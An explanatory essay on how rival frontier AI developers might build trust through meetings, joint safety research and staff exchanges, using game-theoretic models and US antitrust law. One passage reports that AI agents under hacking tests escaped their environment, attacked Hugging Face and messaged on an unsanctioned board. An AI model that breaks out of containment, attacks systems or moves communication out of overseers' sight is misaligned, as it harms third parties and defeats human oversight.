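# Regular meetings, shared safety research and staff exchanges between AI developers as ways to build trust

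## Why rival AI developers would need to trust each other

Regular meetings, shared safety research and staff exchanges give competing frontier AI developers ways to find out whether their rivals take safety as seriously as they do. Frontier developers, often called labs, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. There are few of them. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that four of them founded in 2023 to work on safety practices, research and information sharing, admits only firms that can prove they have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy such models at scale. Its *Membership* page lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

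The argument for contact between rival AI developers starts from a worry about racing. Three OpenAI researchers, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), set out this worry in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They begin with the fact that responsible development takes money and engineers that could otherwise go into making a system more capable or releasing it sooner. By responsible development they mean testing a system while building it, studying its likely effects on society before release, and being willing to delay or drop a project that fails.

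### How a race can make everyone less careful

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, are each a few months from releasing similar systems. Both would like another three months of testing. But if A waits and B doesn't, B gets to market first and may gain the customers, the data and the best recruits. So A cuts its testing short, and B does the same for the same reason. They release at the same time, as they would have if both had waited, but their systems are riskier than either company wanted.

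Rival AI developers face a collective action problem. They would all be better off if everyone cooperated, but each believes it would do better by defecting. Askell and colleagues use "cooperate" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and "defect" to mean failing to maintain it. In the extreme case, they suggest, companies might cut so much safety work that even the winner would gain barely anything.

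Some problems of this kind are better left unsolved. In a price war, for example, the companies would all earn more if they could agree to stop, but their customers benefit because they can't. A race to cut safety is more like pollution, because it harms people who neither make the product nor buy it.

Drug companies also gain from being early, but they don't race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought this was most likely because regulation, liability and the market already penalize them for safety failures. They thought these pressures were weaker for AI because buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, regulators know less than developers do, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can generally move to another. On this view, AI developers have to rely partly on trust in each other where older industries rely on outside rules. The point about regulation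 is now slightly dated, as US states have since passed laws on frontier AI. The law firm Holland & Knight counts these laws among the legal risks for developers that coordinate with each other.

The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that companies benefit from being first, which may not be true. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to settle, and some business researchers have found that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this and present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. To see how bad things could get, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this.

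Whether frontier developers are in such a race today is therefore a factual question, and much of the public evidence is testimony. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". He runs Anthropic, so he is well placed to know, but he also competes in the market he is describing.

### What "trust" means here

Askell and colleagues define trust as the probability that one developer assigns to another's cooperating. If A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B will keep up its safety work, then A's trust in B is 0.7. Whether 0.7 is enough for A to continue its own safety work depends on what A could gain or lose, which the paper sets out in a table of payoffs. In their account, trust is one of five factors that make cooperation more likely. The everyday examples below come from OpenAI's own summary of the paper, *Why responsible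 AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019).

- *High trust*: a company is readier to keep up its safety work the more confident it is that the others will keep up theirs.
- *Shared upside*: it is readier the more it expects to gain when everyone is careful, for instance because good safety norms, set early, prevent failures and misuse.
- *Low exposure*: it is readier the less it would lose by being careful while a rival is not, as with electronics makers who switched to lead-free solder for the European market and had little to fear from a competitor who didn't switch.
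- *Low advantage*: it is readier the less it could gain by cutting corners while others are careful, just as a maker of USB connectors gains little from ignoring the standard and selling a plug that fits almost nothing.
- *Shared downside*: it is readier the worse it expects things to be if everybody cuts corners, a lesson that the US nuclear industry drew from the Three Mile Island accident when it set up and paid for its own inspection body.

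Meetings, joint research and staff exchanges mostly affect trust, though the factors also affect each other. For example, companies have more reason to trust a rival that has less to gain from cheating.

A's trust in B is a belief that B will keep up its safety work, and that belief can be wrong. B is trustworthy only if it actually does keep up the work. Rivals may not trust a careful company that works in secret, and may trust a careless one with good publicity. A programme of contact that raised trust in a company that didn't deserve it would do harm, because A would keep spending on safety while B pulled ahead. Even a sincere company may not deserve trust. Askell and colleagues note that a company may fail to foresee the consequences of investing very little in safety, and so defect without ever deciding to.

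Liking a rival is also different from trusting it. In a 2016 model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, companies can feel more or less enmity towards each other. Enmity makes it more painful to lose to a rival, so it belongs under exposure. Two chief executives who loathe each other could each be nearly certain that the other will run the agreed tests, while two old friends could have real doubts. Warm relations may help in practice, but they are weak evidence of how much a rival spends on testing.

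An outsider who hears that competitors meet regularly in private may suspect collusion. Companies that fix prices cooperate against their customers, whereas cooperation in the sense used here leaves companies free to compete on everything except whether to be careful. Askell and colleagues say explicitly that companies would still compete. The distinction is harder to draw when being careful means going slower. Holland & Knight contrast two agreements that might have much the same motive. In one, rivals promise each other to slow the development of new capabilities, and in the other they fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable. A US court would view the two very differently.

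### Three tools and how they might work

Regular meetings are the simplest of the tools. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, runs standing workstreams on AI and biology, AI and cyber operations, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). Meetings mainly help developers learn about each other's intentions. People say what worries them and what they plan to do about it, and at the next meeting the others can ask how it went. They can also learn that they all share a concern. Askell and colleagues think that this knowledge can be critical for getting cooperation started, and that a mistaken belief that rivals don't share the concern could do damage. But what companies say in meetings is weak evidence of their intentions, because a company that means to cut corners can say the same things as one that doesn't.

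Shared safety research lets developers observe each other's conduct. In collaborative red teaming, people from several organisations attack a model together to find out how it can go wrong. Good testers and tools are much harder to fake than to claim, so each side learns something about what the other really spends on safety. Askell and colleagues expected further benefits, including the technical results and a clearer public picture of who is working on what. When they wrote, there was little explicit collaboration of this kind between companies, partly because research ideas, data and code are hard to separate from product plans.

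In a staff exchange, or secondment, an employee works for a fixed time inside another organisation and then returns. For example, a safety tester from A might spend six months on B's testing team. She would see which results delay a launch and which ones managers let pass, and she would return with colleagues she can telephone when something looks odd. The hope is that people who have worked together will share information that would not pass through formal channels, and will find it harder to mislead each other. Staff exchanges are also the least discussed of these tools in the AI literature. The closest proposal in Askell and colleagues is that a lab might admit external visitors, which they list as one way to be more open. A visitor from a direct rival would see much besides safety practice.

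### How the idea reached practice

The paper, which OpenAI published on 10 July 2019, recommended four strategies: correcting false beliefs about AI development and about how far rivals' interests conflict, doing research together, opening development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding high safety standards. In 2018 OpenAI had already made the unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did.

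Four years later, on 26 July 2023, Anthropic (2023) announced that it was founding the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with safety research first among the forum's objectives. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be...*, described the FMF in *Fortune* as a possible industry lobby. The make-up of the board is consistent with that reading, since four of the six members listed in the FMF's annual report have titles in policy or external affairs. But a body can both lobby and build trust, and the FMF has taken on more than lobbying. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the FMF's own chronology, and in March 2025 the FMF announced an agreement on sharing information.

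On 1 August 2023 came the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI's geopolitics team had hosted with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, borrowed an idea from the Cold War. Confidence-building measures are actions that reduce hostility, keep a conflict from escalating and improve trust between the parties. The participants picked out six that apply to large AI models:

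1. crisis hotlines;
2. sharing of incidents;
3. model, transparency and system cards, which are documents describing a model and its limits;
4. content provenance and watermarks, which show where a text or picture came from;
5. collaborative red teaming and table-top exercises, the latter being rehearsals of a crisis around a table;
6. sharing of data sets and evaluations.

The list overlaps only partly with the three tools. It includes joint research, under red teaming and shared evaluations, but not staff exchanges, or routine meetings as a separate measure. The workshop was also concerned that AI might unsettle the security of states, not that companies might skimp on safety in a commercial race. Still, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, put their names to the list as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

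The subject became urgent in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to target. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. METR, an independent research institute, later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

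On 12 September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave that incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. He asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, and proposed three steps, which he said need not come strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators*: each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents.
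2. *Democratic coordination*: frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way (a footnote mentions waivers of antitrust restrictions).
3. *Global coordination*: the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

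Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the call but doubted that research would slow, and thought companies might instead withhold new capabilities from public release. By November, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, according to Amodei.

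The plan relies more on inspection than on developers getting to know each other. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei urging companies to set standards together voluntarily and predicting that this will go better if permanent evaluators verify what each company does. This fits the 2019 definition of trust as a probability, because an evaluator's report is a reason to raise or lower that probability, and probably a better one than a rival's assurances.

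Amodei also describes a way to improve safety across the industry that needs hardly any trust, which he calls a "race to the top". He writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures. This is plausible for practices that an outsider can see and a recruit might care about. It is less likely to affect a decision to cut two weeks from a round of internal tests, because a rival's recruits would never hear of it.

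## How much trust cooperation takes, and what can raise it

A company that sees a 0.7 chance that its rival will be careful still has to decide whether that is enough to justify cooperating. The answer depends on its payoff in each of four cases, which Askell and colleagues set out in a table. The payoffs below are for the company, A, and its rival, B, faces the same choice. The letters follow their table, and the numbers are only examples.

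| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | a = 4 | b = 0 |
| **A defects** | c = 3 | d = 2 |

With these numbers, A does best when both companies are careful. It does worst when only A is careful, because it pays for the testing and loses the market to B. If A cuts corners while B is careful, A wins the market but also has accidents and a damaged reputation, so its payoff is 3.

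### The trust threshold

Write p for A's trust in B. If A cooperates, it gets a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p. If it defects, it gets c or d with the same probabilities. Cooperating pays when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Rearranging gives p·(a − c) > (1 − p)·(d − b). The left side is what A stands to gain by being careful if B is careful too, and the right side is what it stands to lose if B isn't. As long as a is greater than c and d is greater than b, there is a level of trust above which cooperating pays. This is the trust threshold:

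p* = (d − b) / (a − b − c + d).

In the example, p* is 2/3. Trust of 0.7 just clears it, and trust of 0.6 doesn't.

If b rises from 0 to 1, perhaps because some large customers will wait for a tested product, the threshold falls to 1/2. A company with trust of 0.6 will now keep up its safety work because it is less exposed, even though it trusts B no more than before. With these numbers, raising a by one point, or lowering c or d by one point, also brings the threshold down to 1/2. So contact between developers is only one way to get cooperation, and a buyer who pays extra for tested systems, or a court that makes careless developers pay for accidents, might get it more easily.

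### When more trust does not help

If c, A's payoff from cutting corners while B is careful, rises from 3 to 5, A does better by cutting corners whatever B does. A gets 5 rather than 4 if B is careful, and 2 rather than 0 if B isn't. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a single round no level of trust is enough to make A cooperate. Even if meetings completely convinced A of B's good faith, A would only become surer of getting 5 by cutting corners.

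More trust can even do harm. Suppose one careful developer is enough to prevent a disaster, and the payoffs are a = 3, b = 2, c = 4 and d = 0. A should then be careful only if its trust in B is below 2/3. Above 2/3, it does better by leaving the job to B. Game theorists call this anti-coordination. Askell and colleagues mention it in their footnotes and exclude it from their claim that trust helps.

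It is not clear which of these games the frontier developers are playing. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the usual assumption that it is one. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from remarks that two chief executives made at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers are encouraging, but they fit the Prisoner's Dilemma just as well, because there too each side prefers joint restraint to a joint race. To tell the two games apart, we would need to know whether a chief executive would hold back if his rivals were certain to hold back *whatever his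 own company did*.

### Repeated dealings and the detection lag

Companies deal with each other repeatedly, and repetition can sustain cooperation even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose A and B play it over many rounds, with a = 4, c = 5 and d = 2. Each follows a strategy called a grim trigger, cooperating until it discovers a breach and then defecting for good.

Two more quantities matter. The detection lag, k, is the number of rounds that a breach goes unnoticed. The discount factor, δ, is what a company would give now for a payoff of 1 in the next round, so that a δ of 0.9 means it counts next round's earnings at 90 percent. A company that keeps its word earns a in every round, which is worth a/(1 − δ) in total. A company that breaks it earns c for k rounds and d ever after, which is worth [c·(1 − δ^k) + d·δ^k]/(1 − δ). Keeping its word is at least as good when

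δ^k ≥ (c − a)/(c − d).

The right side compares how much extra a cheat earns in each round before anyone notices, here 1, with how much less it earns in each later round than it did while cheating, here 3. If the other side notices after one round, δ must be at least 1/3, which is easy to meet. The minimum rises to 0.58 if noticing takes two rounds, about 0.76 if it takes four, and about 0.87 if it takes eight.

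Contact between AI developers can help them cooperate even if it doesn't improve their opinions of each other. If company A's testers work alongside company B's, they may notice within weeks that B has dropped a set of tests. Without that contact, A would learn of it only after the release, if at all. Earlier detection reduces what B can gain by cheating. Meetings where each company describes its own work speed up detection only if someone can check the descriptions.

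Trust still matters, because it is also stable for both companies to defect in every round, since neither would gain by being careful alone. Askell and colleagues point out that the useful kind of trust in repeated games is conditional, meaning A needs to believe that B will cooperate if A does and won't if A doesn't. Suppose b is 0, δ is 0.8, and B either plays the grim trigger or never cooperates. If each side notices a breach after one round, A should start by cooperating if it sees at least a 22 percent chance that B is playing the grim trigger. If noticing takes four rounds, the minimum rises to 84 percent. Slower detection raises the minimum because it makes A's own cheating more profitable and leaves A exposed for longer to B's.

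A later model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), reaches much the same conclusion about detection. Two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Once the better model gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Each firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, so there is a lag before the other firm can see them. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms can't keep to a safe pace however short the lag is, and if the risk is high, they can do so however long it is. In between, they can keep to a safe pace only if the lag is below a cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh add that an embedded evaluator such as METR would in effect shorten the lag.

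Their model also shows a weakness in the simple formula. A firm that speeds up in secret keeps its lead after the other finds out. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and progress stays hidden for six months, the cheating firm ends up ahead by three months of full-speed work. The formula leaves out this lead because it gives both firms the same payoff, d, after a breach. If the lead raised the cheating firm's payoff after the breach from 2 to 3 a round, then with a lag of four rounds δ would have to be at least 0.84 instead of 0.76.

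Faster detection may also have an awkward side effect. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can stop developing but can't start again, and it learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The rival may also be a type that never stops, and trust is the probability that it isn't. Fudenberg and Koh find that when news travels too slowly, no level of trust makes it worth stopping first. When it travels faster, there are three zones:

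- with low trust, the firms always race until disaster strikes;
- with middling trust, they may stop at once or race for ever, and either outcome is stable;
- with high trust, two firms that are both willing to stop become less and less likely to race for ever.

The trouble arises in the middle. Quick news makes it safer to stop first, because a willing rival will soon follow. But it also makes it cheaper to carry on until the rival has visibly stopped, and if both firms wait for that, neither stops. In their worked example, with trust of about 8 percent, the firms can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. Speed it up a little and that possibility disappears. Only when news takes less than about 0.56 units does it start to pay to stop first. (The units have no real-world counterpart.)

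If this model is right, a programme that made developers slightly more transparent could therefore do harm. But the result seems to depend heavily on the assumption that stopping is permanent. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can pause and resume, a shorter lag never makes restraint harder to sustain. AI developers can resume, so the later model is probably the better guide on this point.

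Customers can also punish unsafe developers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers that split a market in proportion to their speed. In each round, an unsafe developer has a set chance of being exposed to the public, in which case it earns nothing for that round. If skipping safety made a company one and a half times as fast as its only competitor, it would take 60 percent of the market instead of half. A one-in-six chance of exposure would cancel that gain, not counting what the company saved on testing.

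### How evidence raises trust

Since trust is a probability, A can update it by Bayes' rule. A compares how likely a careful company would be to do what B has just done with how likely a careless one would be. All the numbers below are invented.

A begins with trust of 1/2. B turns up to a safety meeting, as 95 percent of cooperators would and 90 percent of defectors. A's new trust in B is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.51.

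Then take a different piece of evidence. B volunteers a damaging incident that nobody outside knew about, as 60 percent of cooperators would but only 15 percent of defectors. Starting again from 1/2, A's trust rises to

(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.80.

The meeting leaves A's trust well below the 2/3 threshold from the first example, while the disclosure raises it above. Thirteen meetings would also be enough if each were independent evidence, but they aren't, because a company with a reason to attend the first will usually have the same reason to attend the rest. Absence would be stronger evidence than attendance. Only 5 percent of cooperators would miss the meeting, compared with 10 percent of defectors, so an absence would lower A's trust to 1/3.

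Fewer defectors would disclose because they lose more by it. Suppose being trusted is worth 3 to any company. A careful company that discloses loses 2 from bad press, while a careless one loses 5 because the questions that follow would uncover the tests it skipped. The careful company then discloses and the careless one keeps quiet. Economists call an act like this a costly signal, though the name is a bit misleading, since expense alone isn't enough. If every company lost 2 by disclosing, they would all do it and nobody would learn which ones were careful. A large donation to a joint research fund is a poor signal for this reason, as a rich company can afford it whether or not it tests its models. Askell and colleagues suggest in a footnote that companies should be willing to pay more for credible demonstrations that they intend to cooperate.

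Signals can also become less informative. Once everyone knows that disclosure earns trust, a careless company may look for an embarrassing but harmless incident to share. If half the defectors did this, the same disclosure would raise A's trust only to 0.55. A useful programme would ask for things that are hard to stage, such as the full record of an incident and access to the people who handled it.

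Askell and colleagues describe a virtuous circle, in which a company that visibly trusts its rival more gives the rival reason to trust it more in return, and a vicious circle, in which visible distrust leads to more distrust. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators might start a virtuous circle, though making the promise is much easier than letting the evaluators see everything.

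### More than two companies

The Frontier Model Forum has six members, so each has five rivals. If a single careless rival is enough to make being careful a losing choice for A, then A needs all five to be careful. If A's trust in each is 0.9 and their decisions are independent, the probability of that is only 0.59, which is below the threshold of 2/3. A would need trust of about 0.92 in each. Assuming that one careless rival is enough is harsh, since a rival that is far behind may not matter much, but the calculation shows why good relations between two chief executives wouldn't be enough.

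Most models of races with more developers are discouraging too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the 2016 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which any number of teams can race to the bottom on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the same resources are split among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

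More hopefully, in *Racing to Ruin* the reasoning that leads two firms to stop extends to any number, because each firm knows that the others will see it stop and will then face the same choice. This requires perfect information, meaning that every firm sees at once when another stops.

### Vague promises and honest mistakes

The table has only two columns, careful and careless, but companies can invest more or less in safety, and it may not be clear whether one of them is living up to an agreement. Askell and colleagues list this among the shortcomings of their analysis. If the understanding is that everyone will do "adequate testing", and B tests for two weeks when A expected eight, A can't tell whether B has defected. Seeing what B did hardly changes A's trust, because a careful company with a different idea of "adequate" might have done the same. An agreement on named tests would make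 both Bayes' rule and the trigger work better.

Mistakes are a worse problem for the grim trigger, under which a company stops cooperating for good after one apparent breach. Suppose a careful company has a one-in-twenty chance in each round of looking as if it had broken its word. With two such companies, the chance that cooperation survives ten rounds is about 36 percent, though neither has done anything wrong. Askell and colleagues, citing Robert Axelrod's work on repeated games, recommend some forgiveness because it can keep an error from starting a cycle of distrust. But a company that knows it will get away with one breach may decide to commit one.

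Knowing people at the other company might help most when it's unclear whether a rival's action was a mistake, because somebody can call and ask. The call doesn't help if neither side will admit to a mistake. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of nuclear powers in simulated crises, and accidental escalations occurred in 18 of 21 games. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, and the models took their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression. This is weak evidence about companies, but rivals whose lawyers advise them to admit nothing could plausibly show the same silence and suspicion.

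### Races that somebody wins

The grim trigger works only while developers expect more rounds. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to be careful in it, so the threat of retaliation deters no one in the round before, and so on back to the start. Askell and colleagues warn that very fast progress could make AI development more like a single round than a repeated game. They also think the idea that the race has a definite finish is speculative, as it may be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, like those in many industries.

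If a round is a year, a company that discounts the future at 10 percent a year, with the payoffs used above, would keep its word even if a breach took eleven years to come to light, so ordinary impatience is not much of a threat to cooperation. But if there is also an even chance each year that the race ends and there is nothing left to protect, the longest detection lag that cooperation can survive, in whole years, drops from eleven to one. Companies that expect a decisive finish soon therefore need much faster detection than companies that don't, and companies may disagree about which situation they are in.

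Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Inspection may not solve this, because a company that can see its rival is a month from finishing may have more reason to rush than one that can't.

There is some evidence from human players as well as mathematical models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models played the game, gives the rules. An unsafe move advances a company by 1.5 steps and a safe one by 1. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Unsafe moves add to the company's risk of losing everything,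 including the prize. Two companies that always play safe can expect 59 points each. Two that always play unsafe can expect 68 each before accounting for the risk of ruin, so both do better by playing safe only if that risk is above about 13 percent.

In the first study, the players who turned to unsafe moves were those who had fallen behind. They were playing for points, while a company has a board, a reputation and staff who may resign, so companies may behave differently. But if they behave at all similarly, company A's trust in company B should drop when B falls behind, however sincere B was when the two were level. A company that has fallen behind is probably also the least willing to let visitors in.

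### Companies that misjudge their own safety

A developer's payoffs are also beliefs, and they may be wrong. In the first example, the threshold was 2/3. A company that is nervous about releasing an untested system expects less from cutting corners, so c might fall to 2 and d to 1, which lowers the threshold to 1/3. But if a company doubts that its tests catch much, joint caution is worth less to it, and if a falls to 3.5, the threshold rises to 0.8. So a lack of confidence can raise or lower the threshold, depending on whether the developer doubts its safety methods or its system.

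Overconfidence is more clearly harmful. Askell and colleagues note that even developers find it hard to measure how safe their AI systems are, and that a company too sure of its system may invest too little in reducing the risk. If it thinks it would lose almost nothing by skipping the tests, it may rate c above a, and then, in a single round, no amount of trust will keep it careful. A cautious rival that knows this also has less reason to expect cooperation from it.

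Whom an accident would hurt also matters. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of an AI race over many rounds, only the unsafe developer bears the risk. In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster ruins the careful firm along with the careless one, so each firm has a stake in its rival's testing. But those firms also know how large the danger is and agree about it, whereas real developers don't. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint breaks down at any detection lag when the risk is low. Joint research that gave the companies a shared estimate of the risk could change what they do even if it didn't change their opinion of each other, though a low estimate could change their behavior for the worse.

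## What competition law lets rivals discuss

Cooperation is easier to sustain when developers find out quickly what their rivals are doing. But a developer that tells a rival when it will release its next model, or how much computing power it will use to train it, may be breaking competition law. The organisers of meetings, joint research or staff exchanges therefore have to settle, before participants first meet, what they may discuss.

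### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US competition law of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has long read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints, as Holland & Knight explains. The section applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides on its own to hold a model back for three months doesn't break it, even if it hopes others will follow. But an agreement doesn't have to be written down, and a court can infer one from what companies did.

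Some agreements between competitors are illegal *per se*, including those to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output. Once a plaintiff proves that the companies made such an agreement, the court doesn't ask whether it did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, and the choice between these standards often decides the case.

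A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason to a joint project to test models, but it might not do so for a promise by every developer to stop training larger models. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a coordinated pause looks like an output restriction, because rivals would be promising each other to halt work on new models and keep them off the market. A court might therefore condemn the pause without considering the reasons for it. But in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which Felstead quotes for the rule against limiting output, the Supreme Court weighed the effects of a cap on televised college football games because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some things, though it still struck the cap down. AI developers would find this argument harder to use, since each can build a model without the others.

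Even under the rule of reason, courts may give safety little weight. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Courts look for benefits to competition, such as better products, so companies that test each other's models can argue that the testing improves their products. An agreement to slow down would be harder to defend, because the companies would have to argue that their customers are better off with less competition, which is close to what the engineers argued.

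The penalties are large. Courts can fine a company up to $100 million and imprison individuals for up to ten years, though prosecutors generally reserve criminal charges for price fixing and similar offenses. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. State attorneys general can also sue, and Felstead points out that a federal decision not to sue doesn't bind them.

### How an exchange of information can break the law

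When rivals exchange information, a plaintiff can use the exchange as evidence of a hidden agreement on prices or output. The exchange can also be illegal even without such an agreement. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told each other on request what they had last charged particular customers. They hadn't agreed to charge the same, but the Supreme Court still found a violation, because knowing each other's prices had kept prices stable. Courts generally weigh the effects of such exchanges under the rule of reason.

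Sharing release dates can reduce competition in much the same way as sharing prices. Suppose company A is hurrying to release a model in April because it fears that company B will release one in May. If B tells A that it won't be ready until September, A can slow down, and its customers lose some of the benefit of competition because they get the model later. But for someone worried about a race, the extra months may be the main benefit of talking, provided A spends them on testing.

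Lawyers call facts like B's release date competitively sensitive information. The term covers prices, costs, plans and anything else that would help a company predict what its rival will do in the market. Sharing it is riskiest when the information is recent, secret and specific to one company, and when the market has few companies. Old figures and averages are safer to share, but with only five or six developers, even an average can reveal one developer's figures.

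Developers can reduce the risk by giving the information to someone who isn't a competitor. An embedded evaluator, for example, could see B's training schedule and report only whether B had kept its own published commitments. Holland & Knight notes that embedding evaluators doesn't require competitors to coordinate. But if the same evaluators worked at A and told A what they had seen at B, A and B would be exchanging information through a go-between, which a court could treat much like a direct exchange.

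### What can go on the agenda

Technical threats and test methods are the safest subjects. They include ways around a model's safeguards, signs that criminals are misusing models, incident reports and defences that worked. An analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, compares sharing this information to sharing information about cyber threats, which US agencies have long said is unlikely to raise concerns. It helps each company fix its own product and usually reveals little about the company's plans. But a report that an unreleased model broke out of its test environment, for example, also reveals to rivals what that model can do. A company can describe the problem without giving the model's name, size or expected release date.

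US antitrust officials watch cooperation between AI developers even when it is defensive. In April 2026 a reporter asked Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, about reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. He wouldn't comment on the case but said his team monitored this kind of activity, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

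Safety thresholds and common standards are riskier. If developers agree on how to measure a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, buyers and regulators can compare models. But a standard can also keep a competitor's product off the market. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring had packed the annual meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court refused them immunity from antitrust law. AI Central's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* raises a similar worry about AI, since a company that helps set a safety threshold can affect when a competitor's model passes it. Developers can lower the risk by letting smaller companies and outside experts take part, publishing their reasons and leaving each company free to ignore the standard. SAFA, the standards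 body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, will face the same questions.

Development pace, release dates and computing budgets are the most legally risky subjects for rivals to discuss. Holland & Knight lists three things developers might agree to limit: computing power for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. These all go into making the product, so limiting them comes close to limiting output. Agreeing not to hire each other's staff is risky for a similar reason, since companies compete for engineers as well as customers.

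A discussion can drift from a legally safe subject to a risky one within minutes. Two companies might start with methods, such as how to test whether a model can break into a network, and then discuss which test results they would consider dangerous. If one then asks whether the other will hold back its spring release if it gets such a result, it is asking for a competitor's plans. If both companies answer yes, a court may see an agreement.

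The same drift shows up in proposals for a pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, others pause work on similar models, and they all resume once they meet defined safety thresholds. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and high if they sign an agreement to do so. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with a shared auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. He points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

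### The protections that exist and their gaps

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which extended a 1984 law, protects joint research ventures in two main ways. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason. And if the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a winning plaintiff can generally recover only its actual losses instead of three times as much. The agencies then publish the members' names and the venture's general aims.

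The venture can still lose under the rule of reason, and the government can still sue. The Act doesn't protect exchanges about costs, prices or marketing that the research doesn't reasonably require. It also doesn't protect agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, except where they are needed to stop misuse of the venture's secrets or results. Two developers that jointly studied how to detect deceptive models could use the Act, but it wouldn't cover a promise not to train models above a certain size. A 2004 amendment gave similar protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them.

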